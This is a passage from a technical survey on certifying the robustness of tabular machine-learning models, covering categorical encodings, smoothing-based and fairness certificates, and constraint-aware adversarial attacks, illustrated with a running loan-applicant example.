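Ruoss, Balunović and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Certified Individually Fair Representations*, explain why no single limit on each column can represent a change of category. They wanted a network to treat people alike regardless of race. With one-hot columns, a person of the first race is (1, 0, …, 0). If each column can move by up to 0.3, the closest this row can get to the second race is (0.7, 0.3, 0, …, 0), which still represents the first race if one goes by the largest entry. If each column can move by up to 0.9, the allowed rows include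 (0.9, 0.9, …, 0.9), which marks a person as every race at once and so doesn't represent any actual category.

The repair keeps each column between 0 and 1 and makes the columns sum to 1. The search can then reach any race, but not the point (0.9, 0.9, …, 0.9). In the example with 100 columns, adding these rules to the ball of radius 0.04 reduces the largest effect from 4 points to 0.08, because one category can gain weight only if another loses it.

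The repaired set still contains mixtures, such as a person who is 20% one race, 30% another and 50% a third. Ruoss and colleagues found that this worked well in practice. They use the mixtures only in training, when the program searches for rows that the network treats differently. For the certificate, they use an exact solver with variables that can only be 0 or 1 and must sum to 1, so the set of similar people contains only real categories.

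Kireev, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2023), in *Transferable Adversarial Robustness for Categorical Data via Universal Robust Embeddings*, train networks with the same relaxation and assign a cost to each change of category. They note that this is the tightest convex relaxation, meaning the smallest set that contains every category and every mixture of them. An earlier method that required only that the columns not be negative performed significantly worse in their tests.

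### Categories as single numbers

Some software gives each category an integer code. In an example from *Importance measures derived from random forests* (2021), blue eyes are 1, brown eyes 2 and green eyes 3. Scaled to run from 0 to 1, these become 0, 0.5 and 1. A ball of radius 0.5 around a brown-eyed person includes both other colors, but the same ball around a blue-eyed person leaves out green. Numbering the colors in a different order would change which ones a certificate covers.

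*Static analysis of executable files by machine learning methods* (2020) warns that learning algorithms will treat categories with close codes as more similar. The gap between neighboring codes also depends on the number of categories. It is 0.25 in a field with five categories but only about 0.02 in a field with 50. A radius of 0.04 therefore covers no change of category in the five-category field, but it covers a change to a neighboring code in the 50-category field.

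Newer tree programs can avoid this false order. According to XGBoost's user guide *Categorical Data*, a split on a feature declared as categorical tests whether the value equals one category or belongs to a set of them, so the distance between codes has no effect on the model. But a leaf might receive rows with codes 0 and 3 and not those with 1 and 2. The rows that reach it then no longer form a single box, and a verifier that relies on boxes has to treat such splits separately.

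For fields with many categories, *Stochastic gradient descent with gradient estimator for categorical features* (2022) suggests alternatives to one-hot columns, such as leave-one-out encoding, which replaces the category in each training row with the average outcome of the other rows in that category. The distance between two categories is then roughly the difference between their average outcomes.

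Suppose the lender replaces each occupation with the share of past borrowers in that occupation who repaid: 0.92 for nurses, 0.90 for teachers and 0.74 for bartenders. A ball of radius 0.04 around a teacher includes nurses, but a ball of the same radius around a bartender includes neither of the other occupations. A bartender who lies to get a loan would choose an occupation with a much better repayment record, which the ball leaves out. It covers only false answers that would help an applicant little.

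Averages over small groups are also unreliable. In an occupation with ten past borrowers, one wrongly recorded default changes the code by 0.1, more than twice this radius.

### Hashed columns and learned embeddings

A field such as an employer's name can have thousands of values. Hashing uses a fixed formula to assign each name to one of a smaller number of columns, and the resulting groups are arbitrary. If 10,000 employers share 250 columns, each column stands for about 40 employers. Replacing an employer with another from the same column leaves the row unchanged, so a certificate of any radius covers it. Replacing it with one from a different column changes the row by 1 in L-infinity distance, as with one-hot columns.

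A neural network can instead learn an embedding, a short list of numbers for each category. Kireev and colleagues write this as a matrix multiplied by the one-hot columns, which picks out the list for the chosen category. How close two occupations end up depends on the training. A ball around one occupation's embedding might contain the embeddings of a few others, but most of its points don't correspond to any occupation.

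The radius of such a ball has no fixed meaning either. Doubling every number in the embedding and halving the next layer's weights on them doubles all distances between categories without changing the network's outputs.

Ruoss and colleagues deal with this by calculating a radius large enough to cover everyone who counts as similar to a given person, including people of other races. The first part of their network converts each person's row into a list of 20 numbers. An exact solver finds the largest L-infinity distance between the given person's list and the list of anyone similar, and this distance becomes the radius. They then use a second proof to check that the rest of the network gives the same decision throughout the ball.

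The ball now contains every relevant change of category, whatever the scale of the embedding. It also contains lists that no similar person would produce, so the second proof can fail even for someone whose decision would never change.

### Soil types in a forest benchmark

In covtype, one of the benchmarks that Chen and colleagues used, 44 of the 54 columns are yes/no fields. Each row describes a 30-by-30-meter cell of forest in northern Colorado, and the model predicts which of seven types of tree cover grows there. UCI Machine Learning Repository's *Covertype* (1998) lists ten numerical columns, such as elevation and slope, four 0/1 columns for the wilderness area and 40 for the soil type. The 44 yes/no columns therefore record only two facts about each cell.

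Chen and colleagues computed exact values of r* for 50 cells. The average was 0.028 for an ordinary boosted-tree model and 0.046 for a robustly trained one. A ball with either radius contains no cell with a different soil type or wilderness area, because any such cell is at least 1 away. If the trees split the yes/no columns at 0.5, a ball would need a radius about 18 times the ordinary model's average to reach any of those splits.

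Fifty values with an average of 0.028 add up to 1.4, so at most two of them can be 0.5 or more. The published average therefore mainly describes how far the ten numerical measurements can move while soil and wilderness area stay fixed. It doesn't show whether the prediction would change if the soil type were recorded incorrectly.

The encoding affects what this radius covers. If the file had instead used a single column with soil types numbered from 1 to 40, neighboring types would be 1/39, or about 0.026, apart after scaling, so a ball of radius 0.028 would include the types numbered just before and after the recorded one.

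Trees don't always split yes/no columns at 0.5. Ecosyste.ms' *robusttrees*, which reproduces the instructions for Chen and colleagues' training program, notes that the benchmark files leave out zeros and that XGBoost treats the gaps as missing values. The instructions recommend writing the zeros back in, because a small change to a missing value isn't clearly defined. In *xgboost plot tree binary feature interpretation*, a programmer reports splits at about −0.00000095 on columns that hold only 0 and 1. If a verifier read the gaps as zeros, they would be less than a millionth from such a threshold, and the verifier could report a tiny r* for a meaningless change.

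Robust training can also make a model depend more on its categories. Chen and colleagues trained the robust covtype model with a radius of 0.2 and used no radius above 0.3 on any data set. At these radii, a split at 0.5 on a yes/no column counts as safe, while a split on elevation is at risk for every cell near the threshold. This difference can push training toward yes/no columns.

Horváth and colleagues, who also certify changes of category, found that models trained on both numerical and categorical features from census and credit data were significantly more robust to numerical changes than models trained on the numerical features alone. If the lender trained its model on both kinds of features, part of any gain in certified radius might come from relying more on home ownership, the answer that applicant B can falsify.

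## Can changes of category be certified directly?

Applicant B's false answer about housing lies far outside the certified ball, even though it is only one wrong entry on the form. The L0 distance counts changed features, so it counts this answer as one change. An L0 certificate of radius r0 proves that the model's decision stays the same however someone alters up to r0 features. Each field counts as one feature, so replacing one occupation with another is one change even though it alters two one-hot columns.

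### Counting changed fields

Allowing only a few fields to change still covers many possible rows. The Adult census data, as Horváth and colleagues use them, have eight categorical fields, each with 2 to 42 possible values. Changing one field of a person's row can produce 94 other rows, changing two can produce 3,296, and changing three can produce 58,282.

If the model is a sum of one-split trees, a verifier doesn't have to check these rows one by one, because each field adds its own amount to the total regardless of the other fields. The verifier finds the most harmful value of each field, calculates how much it would move the total, and adds up the r0 largest effects. This is why Wang and colleagues could give fast exact proofs for such models under the L0 distance.

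Counting changed features suits numerical features less well, because a single change can be of any size. Applicant A has no L0 certificate even for r0 = 1, because changing only A's income to zero turns the approval into a refusal.

A joint certificate sets a distance for the numerical features and a count for the categorical ones, and proves that the decision stays the same when both kinds of feature change within those limits at once. Applicant A has a joint certificate for one changed category and ε = 0.05, because no other housing answer would lower A's total. Applicant B has no joint certificate for one changed category at any numerical radius, because the false answer alone is enough to win approval.

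### Smoothing a sum of one-split trees

Horváth and colleagues built the first joint certificates of this kind. Their numerical distance is L1 or L2, so the features share one allowance and the verifier cannot simply take each feature's worst value. They get around this with randomized smoothing, which replaces a model with a majority decision over noisy copies of the input. The smoothed model adds random noise to the numerical features, asks what the original model would decide, and returns the decision that is most probable under the noise. If the noise follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ, and the winning decision has probability p, no change with an L2 distance below

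R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

can alter the smoothed model's decision. Here Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. A decision with a probability of 84% gets a radius of about one σ, and one with a probability of 50% gets a radius of zero.

For most models, nobody can calculate p exactly. The usual procedure is to run the model on about 100,000 noisy copies of each row and estimate p from the results, so the guarantee holds only with a stated confidence, typically 99.9%. For one-split trees, p can be calculated exactly. The method first groups the trees by the feature they test, as Andriushchenko and Hein do. The noise is independent across features, so the groups' outputs are independent too.

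The calculation then takes the features one at a time and keeps a table of every total reached so far, with its probability. When it adds feature i, it updates the table by the rule

P_i(t) = Σ_j P_{i−1}(t − v_ij) × p_ij

where v_ij is the feature's output in the j-th interval between its thresholds and p_ij is the probability that the noisy value lands in that interval. This is dynamic programming, a technique that stores partial results so as not to compute them again. Without further measures the number of different totals could multiply with every feature. Horváth and colleagues round each tree's output to a grid of about 100 values, so that many combinations share a total and the table stays small.

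To illustrate the steps with the lender's model, suppose the noise has a standard deviation of 0.05, equivalent to $10,000 of income and 5 percentage points of the debt ratio. Applicant A's housing tree always gives −1 because the method adds no noise to categories. A's income is 1.5 standard deviations above its threshold, so the income tree gives +1 with probability 0.933, and the total so far is 0 with probability 0.933 and −2 with probability 0.067. A's debt ratio is one standard deviation below its threshold, so the last tree gives +1 with probability 0.841. Multiplying and adding these probabilities gives the first column of the table.

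| Total | A, renting | B, renting | B, claiming to own |
|---|---|---|---|
| +3 | 0 | 0 | 0.148 |
| +1 | 0.785 | 0.148 | 0.796 |
| −1 | 0.204 | 0.796 | 0.056 |
| −3 | 0.011 | 0.056 | 0 |
| Smoothed decision | approve | refuse | approve |
| Probability of that decision | 0.785 | 0.852 | 0.944 |

For unchanged categories, A's approval has an L2 radius of 0.039 and B's refusal has one of 0.052.

The method handles categorical fields last. For each one, it computes the worst effect, which is the difference between the field's present contribution and its most harmful one. It adds up the r0 largest effects and shifts the distribution by the total. It then computes p from the shifted distribution and converts it into a radius as before. Because the effects are additive, choosing the largest ones gives the worst combination.

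B's third column is its second column shifted up by 2. The probability of refusal is now only 0.056, so no joint certificate exists. A's worst effect is zero, so A keeps its radius of 0.039 even if one category changes.

The certificate applies to the smoothed model, which doesn't always agree with the original. If B pays $250 less a month on debts, the ratio falls to exactly 0.35 and the lender's original model approves the loan. The smoothed model still rejects it, because half of the noisy copies have a ratio above the threshold and some of the others have too low an income. B would have to cut the payments by about $272 to get the smoothed model's approval. A lender that wants to rely on the certificate has to make its decisions with the smoothed model.

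### Results on census and credit data

Horváth and colleagues report balanced certified accuracy, the average of the certified accuracies of the two classes. They tested on Adult and on Credit, a data set of loan applicants with 13 categorical and 7 numerical features. They standardized the numerical features, so a radius of 0.5 allows a total change of half a standard deviation. In Adult, that is about six and a half years of age if no other numerical feature changes.

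| Categories that may change | Adult, numbers fixed | Adult, L2 radius 0.5 | Credit, numbers fixed | Credit, L2 radius 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 77.5% | 68.1% | 74.1% | 67.3% |
| 1 | 66.0% | 53.9% | 52.7% | 41.7% |
| 2 | 51.4% | 37.5% | 29.3% | 23.8% |
| 3 | 36.7% | 24.1% | 13.6% | 7.8% |

One wrong category lowers certified accuracy in these models more than a numerical change of half a standard deviation. On Credit, the wrong category lowers it by 21 percentage points and the numerical change by 7. A model that gave everyone the same decision would score 50% in every cell of the table, so only the upper rows show a model that is both informative and provably stable.

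The starting figure for Credit, with nothing changed, depends on which rows are in the test set. Averaged over five different splits, it was 65.3%, and it fell to 48.2%, 29.8% and 14.2% when one, two and three categories were allowed to change. The averages for Adult stayed within about one percentage point of the figures in the table.

The drop also depends on how many fields the classifier uses. A data set of breast biopsies has three numerical fields and only two categorical ones, so changing one category alters half of the categorical evidence about a patient. With the numerical fields fixed, balanced certified accuracy fell from 78.1% to 46.7% when one category could change and to 12.8% when both could. A data set of mushrooms has 22 categorical fields and no numerical ones, so three changes alter a small part of the evidence. Balanced certified accuracy there fell only from 90.4% to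 70.7% with three changes allowed.

Part of the robustness comes from a restriction on the models. In the joint experiments, each category contributes either 0.375 or 0.625, depending on which class is more common among the training rows with that category. Changing one field can therefore move the average output by at most 0.25 divided by the number of trees. Horváth and colleagues note that choosing these values freely would make the model slightly more accurate on unchanged rows but much less accurate in the worst case. The restriction also discards information, since a field with 42 values sorts people into at most two groups.

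For the L2 distance, training and certification together took only 47 seconds on Adult and 2 seconds on Credit, and nearly all of that time went to the numerical features.

### Deeper trees and other models

The method depends on each feature having a separate effect. A deeper tree can test housing only for people with low incomes, so the effect of a false housing answer depends on income. Horváth and colleagues extend their calculation to deeper trees as long as no two trees use the same feature, which includes any single tree. The extension does not cover ordinary random forests or boosted ensembles, because their trees reuse features. They consider this a minor limitation because earlier tests found deeper ensembles much easier to fool. That is a reason to prefer one-split trees, but it doesn't help a lender who wants to know how its existing deeper ensemble behaves.

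An exact solver of the kind Kantchelian and colleagues introduced can handle the general case, but slowly. For each categorical field, we add a variable that is 1 if the field has changed and 0 otherwise, and we require these variables to sum to at most r0.

Smoothing can also be applied directly to categories, and it works with any type of model. *Efficient Robustness Certificates for Discrete Data* (Bojchevski, Klicpera and Günnemann, 2020) randomly flips 0/1 entries and takes the majority decision over the flipped copies. Suppose the noise flips a yes/no field with a probability of 30%, and the model refuses 90% of the noisy copies of an applicant's row and accepts the other 10%. Changing the applicant's answer produces the same possible copies, but in different proportions. In the worst case, all the accepted copies contain the opposite answer. Copies with that answer make up 30% of the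 total, so the model accepts a third of them. For the changed row, they make up 70% of the total, so the model accepts at most about 23% of all copies and refuses at least about 77%. The majority decision is still refusal, so the certificate covers the changed answer.

In practice the model has to run on many random copies, so this guarantee holds only with high probability and not with certainty.

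Bojchevski and colleagues developed the method mainly for network data, such as links between documents, where nearly all entries are 0. In one network of 2,810 nodes, flipping each entry with a probability of 1% would add about 28 random links per node, while the average node has six. They therefore use a lower flipping probability for zeros than for ones, and set separate limits on how many entries an attacker may add and delete. One-hot columns are mostly zeros too. Changing one category deletes a 1 and adds a 1 elsewhere, so a limit of one addition and one deletion covers it. That limit also covers some impossible rows, which have two categories or none. A version of the method for fields with more than two values avoids these rows.

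Feature partitioning certifies a number of changed fields without adding noise. It divides the fields into separate groups, trains a model on each group, and takes a vote among the models. Each field is used by only one model, so changing it can shift at most one vote. If 15 of 21 models vote for approval, changing four fields leaves a majority of at least 11 to 10, but changing five could reverse the decision. The certificate is therefore r0 = 4. It covers both numerical and categorical fields, and the models can be of any type, including boosted ensembles and neural networks. The drawback is that no model uses all the fields. If income and monthly debt are in different groups, no model can compare them, which may make the vote less accurate.

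### A postcode counts as much as a diagnosis

All these certificates treat every change of category alike. Suppose a hospital model's inputs include a patient's postcode and diagnosis. A mistyped postcode doesn't change the patient's illness, so it shouldn't change the model's decision, but a different diagnosis often should. A certificate with r0 = 1 requires the same decision in both cases, and a model can meet this requirement by giving the diagnosis too little weight. If the proof fails, certified accuracy doesn't show which field was responsible.

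The certified count can also be too small to cover ordinary events. When a patient moves house, their postcode, region and local clinic may all change, and a certificate with r0 = 2 doesn't cover three changed fields. Within a single field, a change to a neighboring level of education counts the same as a change to a distant one.

One remedy is to count changes to only some of the fields. For a sum of one-split trees, the greedy step works with any chosen set of fields, so the lender could count changes to the answers that applicants give without proof and hold the verified answers fixed. Another remedy is to give each change its own weight. Work on fairness takes a more direct approach by specifying which fields may change.

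### Naming the fields that may change

Ruoss and colleagues define several similarity relations, which Ranzato and colleagues adapted for trees. The noise relation is the usual ball of 0.3 standard deviations around the numerical features. Under the category relation, two records are similar if they differ only in specific fields. These are gender in Adult and German credit, race in Compas (criminal records used to predict reoffending), state in Crime (statistics on US communities), and gender and age group in Health (insurance claims).

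Both groups also combine the two relations, and they use nearly the same name for different combinations. Ranzato and colleagues take the union, so two people are similar if they differ only by noise or only by category. Ruoss and colleagues let two people differ in both ways at once.

The union is a weaker requirement because it doesn't include both changes at once. Suppose a homeowner with applicant A's income and debt ratio applies. All three trees output +1, for a total of +3. At ε = 0.06 the ratio can rise above 0.35, which lowers the total to +1. Losing the home also lowers it to +1. The model approves the loan in both cases, so the homeowner has a certificate for the union. If both changes happen together, the total is −1 and the model refuses the loan.

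Certifying the union means certifying each of its two parts separately. If gender is the only named field and has two recorded values, the union adds one row to the noise ball, the same person with the other gender. Allowing both changes at once adds a second ball of the same size around that row.

Ranzato and colleagues tested ordinary random forests and single trees that they trained to be fair. The table gives the share of test rows with a certificate. This share includes rows that the model classifies wrongly, so it isn't a certified accuracy.

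| Data set | Forest, category | Forest, noise | Forest, union | Fair tree, union |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 91.7% | 85.4% | 77.5% | 95.2% |
| Compas | 48.0% | 35.5% | 30.9% | 86.0% |
| Crime | 86.2% | 31.8% | 32.1% | 75.2% |
| German credit | 91.5% | 92.0% | 90.0% | 99.5% |
| Health | 7.8% | 47.7% | 2.9% | 97.0% |

The Health forest keeps its prediction for fewer than 8% of patients when their gender and age group are allowed to change, which a noise ball alone would not have revealed. For Crime, the share certified for the union is larger than the share certified for noise by one of 399 test rows. This should be impossible, because any row certified for the union is also certified for noise. A time limit may explain the discrepancy, since the forest for this data set took about two seconds per row to verify, far longer than any other.

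A model can also score high because it barely distinguishes between people. The fair tree for German credit has two leaves, so it splits applicants only once. Its balanced accuracy is 52.5%, hardly better than giving everyone the same answer, while the forest's is 63.6%. On four of the five data sets, the fair tree passed the category test for every person, but any tree that never splits on gender or race passes automatically.

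Robustness is harder to certify when noise and a category can change together, at least for models without special training. For an ordinary network, Ruoss and colleagues certified 47.5% of people in the Adult dataset when noise and gender could change together, compared with 59.0% for noise alone and 79.9% for gender alone. Training for the combined changes raised the 47.5% to 97.6%. On data about law students, where race and gender could change along with the numerical features, training raised the share only from 11.6% to 28.9%.

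### The failing share of the input space

These percentages describe the people in a test set. Zhao, Toda and Kitamura (2025), in *Quantitative Verification of Fairness in Tree Ensembles*, measure how much of the whole input space fails. They choose a tolerance for each ordinary feature, a list of sensitive features, and a level of confidence κ. An input fails if the model is more than κ confident about it and some permitted change reverses the decision. A permitted change alters at least one sensitive feature and may also move the ordinary ones within their tolerances, so the definition tests both kinds of change together. The share that passes is

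1 − (size of the failing region ÷ size of the region with confidence above κ).

Within each of the ensemble's boxes, the decision and the confidence are constant. A solver looks for pairs of boxes with opposite decisions that a permitted change could connect. For each pair, the method widens the second box by the tolerances and finds its overlap with the first, which is the part of the first box from which a permitted change can reach the second. It adds up these parts without double counting to get the size of the failing region. The method gives priority to the largest boxes, and stopping it early still gives valid upper and lower limits on that size.

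Zhao and colleagues tested boosted ensembles of 50 trees, each up to three levels deep, on five data sets. With no confidence threshold, they obtained exact answers in all 25 settings, taking about two minutes on average and never more than ten. When only the sensitive feature could change, changing age reversed the decision in 8.2% of the input space for a bank's marketing data and in 0.36% for Adult. Changing gender reversed it in 2.2% of the space for German credit and nowhere for Adult.

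Even a tiny failing share of the space can contain many counterexamples. For age in German credit, the share was only 0.04%, but a random sample of one million inputs from that region yielded 999,987 counterexamples. The method slows down sharply for larger ensembles because it compares pairs of boxes.

The share of the input space can also differ from the share of applicants. In the lender's model, the housing answer decides the outcome whenever the income tree and the debt-ratio tree disagree. If incomes run from zero to $200,000 and ratios from 0 to 1, the trees disagree in 58% of the input space. Most of that region combines an income above $45,000 with a ratio above 0.35. But if nine out of ten real applicants earn more than $45,000 and have a ratio below 0.35, a false answer about housing could change the decision for at most one applicant in ten.

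## What if the fields of a row are tied together by rules?

Applicant A earns $60,000 a year and pays $1,500 a month on debts, which gives a debt-to-income ratio of 0.30. If A's income falls, the lender's software recalculates the ratio, so two of the model's inputs, income and the ratio, change together. An L-infinity ball lets the two inputs vary independently, so it contains rows in which the ratio rises while income and debt stay the same. No applicant can produce such a row.

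A domain constraint is a rule that every feasible row obeys. *Constrained Adaptive Attack* (Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2024) sorts these rules into four types: fields that an attacker cannot change, minimum and maximum values, data types (continuous, whole-number or categorical), and relationships between fields. The table splits some of these types further by whether a verifier can express the rule as a separate interval for each column.

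| Rule | Example | Do separate intervals express it? |
|---|---|---|
| Range | Age runs from 0 to 120 | Yes |
| Unchangeable field | A borrower cannot edit a credit bureau's records | Yes, with an interval of zero width |
| Whole number | Late payments | Yes, after rounding the ends and the thresholds |
| Valid category | Exactly one housing answer | Only for yes/no fields |
| Inequality between fields | Open accounts cannot outnumber total accounts | No |
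| Condition | A web address that contains "http" also contains a slash | No |
| Equation | The debt ratio equals debt divided by income | No |

Unlike the other rules, the rule that a field cannot change depends on who is making the change. A borrower cannot edit a credit bureau's records, but a clerk at the bureau can enter them wrongly. The equation for the debt ratio holds no matter who supplies the figures.

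### One event, two changed inputs

Applicant A has a certificate at ε = 0.05. Suppose A's income falls to $50,000 and the debt payments stay at $1,500 a month. Scaled income drops from 0.30 to 0.25, the most the ball allows. But monthly income is now $4,167, so the ratio rises to 0.36 and the model refuses the loan. The ratio moved by 0.06, which is more than ε, so the certificate doesn't cover the new row.

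A can lose up to $8,571 a year before the ratio reaches 0.35, at an income of $51,429. Someone who looked only at the income column would conclude that A could lose $10,000 and keep the approval. Likewise, a raise of $9,000 lowers applicant B's ratio from 0.40 to 0.348, and the model changes its refusal to an approval. The raise moves B's scaled income by only 0.045, which seems to fall within a certificate at 0.049.

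The size of this effect depends on the applicant. Losing a sixth of one's income multiplies the ratio by 1.2, which adds 0.06 to a ratio of 0.30 but 0.12 to a ratio of 0.60. To check whether a certificate covers an event, one has to recalculate every derived field and then see whether the whole row lies inside the ball.

The rule can also produce a false alarm. Suppose tax records confirm A's income and a credit bureau confirms A's debts, so neither figure can change. A verifier run at ε = 0.06 will still fail to prove robustness, and it may return a counterexample with an income of $60,000 and a ratio of 0.36. This row is impossible, because A's monthly debts of $1,500 are 30% of a monthly income of $5,000. A could still give a false answer about housing, but that would only raise the model's total, so no realistic change can make A lose the loan.

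### Proofs and attacks err in opposite directions

Let r*_F be the distance from a row to the nearest feasible row that gets a different decision. The feasible rows are only some of the rows in the input space, so the nearest of them cannot be closer than the nearest row of any kind:

certified radius ≤ r* ≤ r*_F ≤ distance to any feasible counterexample

A proof that covers the whole ball also covers the feasible rows inside it, so the certificate remains valid if the proof ignores the rules. The certified radius may, however, be smaller than it needs to be.

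This reasoning doesn't carry over to attacks, because an attack that ignores the rules may find an impossible row, and the distance to that row is an upper limit on r* but not on r*_F. Testers often discard impossible rows and count the attack as a failure. This makes the model look safer than it is, because the attack isn't designed to keep looking for a feasible counterexample once the model has misclassified an impossible row.

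Suppose an attack may move each of A's inputs by up to 0.07. It raises the ratio to 0.36 without changing income, and stops because the model now refuses the loan. A validity check rejects the changed row as infeasible, so the tester records A's approval as robust. That record is wrong, because the same ball contains a feasible row, with an income of $50,000 and a ratio of 0.36, for which the model also refuses the loan.

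### Attacks that obey the rules

In a companion paper, *Tabular Bench* (2024), Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy measured how much this matters. They tested five neural network designs on five data sets whose rules they could write down.

| Data set | Task | Features | Rules between fields |
|---|---|---|---|
| CTU | Detecting hijacked computers | 756 | 360 |
| LCLD | Credit scoring | 28 | 9 |
| Malware | Detecting malicious programs | 24,222 | 7 |
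| URL | Detecting phishing addresses | 63 | 14 |
| WiDS | Survival in intensive care | 186 | 31 |

The number of rules depends partly on who writes them down. For LCLD, a dataset of loans from the company Lending Club, the paper counts nine rules in its main text and ten in its appendix. Another team that used the same benchmark file worked with six.

The attack first follows the model's gradient toward a wrong decision, with a penalty for every broken rule. After each step, it recalculates any field that an equation defines from the other fields. If this stage fails, an evolutionary search repeatedly alters a population of candidate rows and keeps those that do best at causing a wrong decision, staying close to the original row, and obeying the rules.

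For LCLD, the accuracies below are the shares of bad loans that the model recognizes. Impossible rows count as failed attacks.

| Model | No attack | Attack ignores rules | Attack obeys rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| TabTransformer | 69.5% | 69.5% | 7.9% |
| RLN | 68.3% | 68.3% | 0.0% |
| VIME | 67.0% | 67.0% | 2.4% |
| STG | 66.4% | 66.4% | 53.6% |
| TabNet | 67.4% | 67.4% | 0.4% |
| TabTransformer, adversarial training | 73.9% | 73.9% | 70.3% |

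The attack that ignored the rules never produced a valid row that fooled a model, so all five ordinary models looked equally safe. The attack that followed the rules showed that STG's robustness differed from the others', and that adversarial training, in which the model learns from attacked rows, helped.

Under ordinary training, Simonetto and colleagues found no relation between a model's accuracy under attacks that ignore the rules and its accuracy under attacks that obey them. On the phishing data, they trained one TabTransformer on real rows alone and another on a mixture of real and synthetic rows. The attack that ignored the rules left the first model with 82.5% accuracy and the second with 5.1%, while the attack that obeyed them left 8.9% and 4.9%. When they combined adversarial training with synthetic data, the two kinds of accuracy rose and fell together for three of the five model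 designs.

Even an attack that obeys the rules can't prove that a model is robust. Against the ordinary TabTransformer on LCLD, an older attack that took the rules into account left accuracy at 69.5%, the same as with no attack. On the same model, the improved slope-following stage alone reduced accuracy to 27.1%, and adding the evolutionary search reduced it to 7.9%. A better search might also lower the adversarially trained model's 70.3% accuracy.

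Rules leave an attacker fewer rows to choose from, but they protect models less than some researchers had concluded from earlier attacks, which missed many of the rows that remained. *CaFA* (Ben-Tov, Deutch and colleagues, 2025) presents an attack that suits each step to the type of column, then uses a logic solver to adjust the result until it obeys the rules. With the kind of rules used in the earlier work, up to 87.6% of attacks produced a valid row that fooled the model, compared with at most 60.0% before.

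Tabular foundation models, a newer type of model, are also vulnerable. They learn from large numbers of synthetic tables, then classify new rows by comparing them with labeled examples, without further training. In *On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models*, Djilani, Simonetto and colleagues (2025) attacked two of them on LCLD with changes that obeyed the dataset's rules. Accuracy fell to 8.5% for TabPFNv2 and 10.2% for TabICL, compared with 52.6% for STG. Replacing some of the labeled examples with attacked rows raised a foundation model's accuracy under attack from 9.9% to 41.2%.

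### When to apply the rules

In *FraudBench*, Zeng, Bi and colleagues (2026) isolate the effect of when the rules are enforced. They ran the same attack on the same neural networks and either removed impossible rows afterward or enforced the rules at every step. A third version also froze the fields that an attacker could not influence. The table gives the average number of valid rows that changed the model's decision.

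| Data set | Rules applied afterward | Rules applied during the attack | Also with frozen fields |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lending Club | 3.7 | 2,071.0 | 2,832.3 |
| IEEE-CIS (online payments) | 0.0 | 93.7 | 4.3 |
| Sparkov (simulated card payments) | 0.0 | 17.0 | 13.0 |

The main rule for Lending Club is the formula for a monthly instalment:

instalment = loan × r(1 + r)^t ÷ ((1 + r)^t − 1)

where r is the monthly interest rate and t is the number of months. A $10,000 loan at 1% a month over 36 months costs $332.14 a month. If an attack raises the loan to $11,000, the instalment has to become $365.36. An attack that moves the four fields independently will almost never satisfy the formula by chance. Zeng and colleagues therefore overwrite the instalment after every step with the value that the other three fields imply.

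On Lending Club, freezing fields raised the number of valid successes, even though it restricts what an attacker can change. The attack changed about 2,830 decisions with or without frozen fields. When no fields were frozen, about 27% of the altered rows broke some other rule, probably because the attack also changed bureau records such as the numbers of open and total accounts. With those records frozen, the attack could not break any of the other rules. On the online payments, the model relied heavily on fields that the attacker could not change, and freezing them removed most of the successes. On the simulated card payments, freezing removed only about a quarter.

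Removing impossible rows after an attack can make a weak model look almost unharmed. Zeng and colleagues score how well a model ranks bad cases above good ones. For Lending Club, the score was 0.308 without an attack and 0.105 under an attack run without enforcing the rules. Removing the impossible rows brought it back to 0.306, but it fell to 0.105 again when the attack produced only rows that satisfied the rules. Filtering can also change which model seems best. Under Square Attack on the online payments data, a neural network ranked first before filtering and boosted trees ranked first afterward.

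*Realistic Robustness Evaluation of Tabular Data Driven Models* reports a similar contrast for boosted trees that detect network intrusions. When the HopSkipJump attack ignored column types, it changed 81.8% of decisions, but it put values as high as 247,739 in columns that hold only 0 and 1. Discounting such rows reduced the figure to 0.12%. A version that restored valid categories and whole numbers changed 42.9% of decisions. The tool's worst-case robustness score, out of 100, was 73 for the attacks that ignored column types and 13 for the set that respected them.

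Part of this drop comes from adding a stronger attack. The second set included A2PM, an attack designed for tables that has no counterpart in the first set. The score of 13 is due entirely to A2PM, and without it the same formula would give about 55. The tool does not yet enforce rules between fields.

Some attacks only reduce how badly rows break the rules. In *Constraint-Guided Prediction Refinement via Deterministic Diffusion Trajectories*, Dogoulis, Bernier and colleagues (2025) compared four attacks on Lending Club data by accuracy and by the average size of the violations. The most damaging attack lowered accuracy to 30.8% but had the largest average violation, 157.8. Their own attack lowered accuracy to 39.8%, with an average violation of 1.8. You can't tell from a small average violation how many rows obey every rule, and a row that breaks even one is not a feasible counterexample.

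### Adding rules to a verifier

The verifier itself must account for the rules to prove that no feasible row in the ball changes the decision. An exact solver of the kind Kantchelian and colleagues introduced uses a mixed-integer program, a list of linear equations and inequalities in which some variables must be whole numbers. The program can have one variable for each feature and a 0/1 variable for each leaf. Its constraints require each tree to reach exactly one leaf that matches the feature values. The solver then searches the ball for a row with a different decision.

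A linear rule adds another line to this list. For example, the user can require that open accounts minus total accounts be at most zero. If the solver then proves that no solution exists, the certificate covers every row in the ball that obeys the rule. The result is still exact, but the solver can still take more than an hour per row on a large ensemble.

The equation for the debt ratio isn't linear, because it says that the ratio times income equals debt, and both the ratio and income can vary. For a tree, there is an easy way around this. The tree only needs to know whether the ratio is above a threshold, and since income is positive,

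debt ÷ monthly income > 0.35 exactly when debt − 0.35 × monthly income > 0

The second form is linear in debt and income, so the verifier can drop the ratio column and replace each threshold on that column with an inequality of this kind. The user states the allowed changes in dollars, and no row in the search can have a ratio that contradicts its income and debt.

Suppose the lender wants to know whether A keeps the loan if annual income falls by up to $5,000 and monthly debt rises by up to $100. In the worst case, A earns $4,583 a month and pays $1,600 toward debt, just below the limit of $1,604 (35% of income), so the proof succeeds. If annual income may fall by $10,000 while debt stays the same, A's $1,500 payment can exceed the limit, which drops to $1,458, and the solver returns a counterexample that could really happen. If documents fix both income and debt, the false alarm at a ratio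 of 0.36 disappears.

This substitution doesn't work for a neural network, whose output depends on the exact value of the ratio. The instalment formula is also harder to handle. If the rate and the number of months are fixed, the instalment is a constant multiple of the loan, so the rule is linear. If the number of months can take only a few values, a solver can check them one at a time. If the rate can also vary continuously, a linear program needs upper and lower bounds in place of the exact curve.

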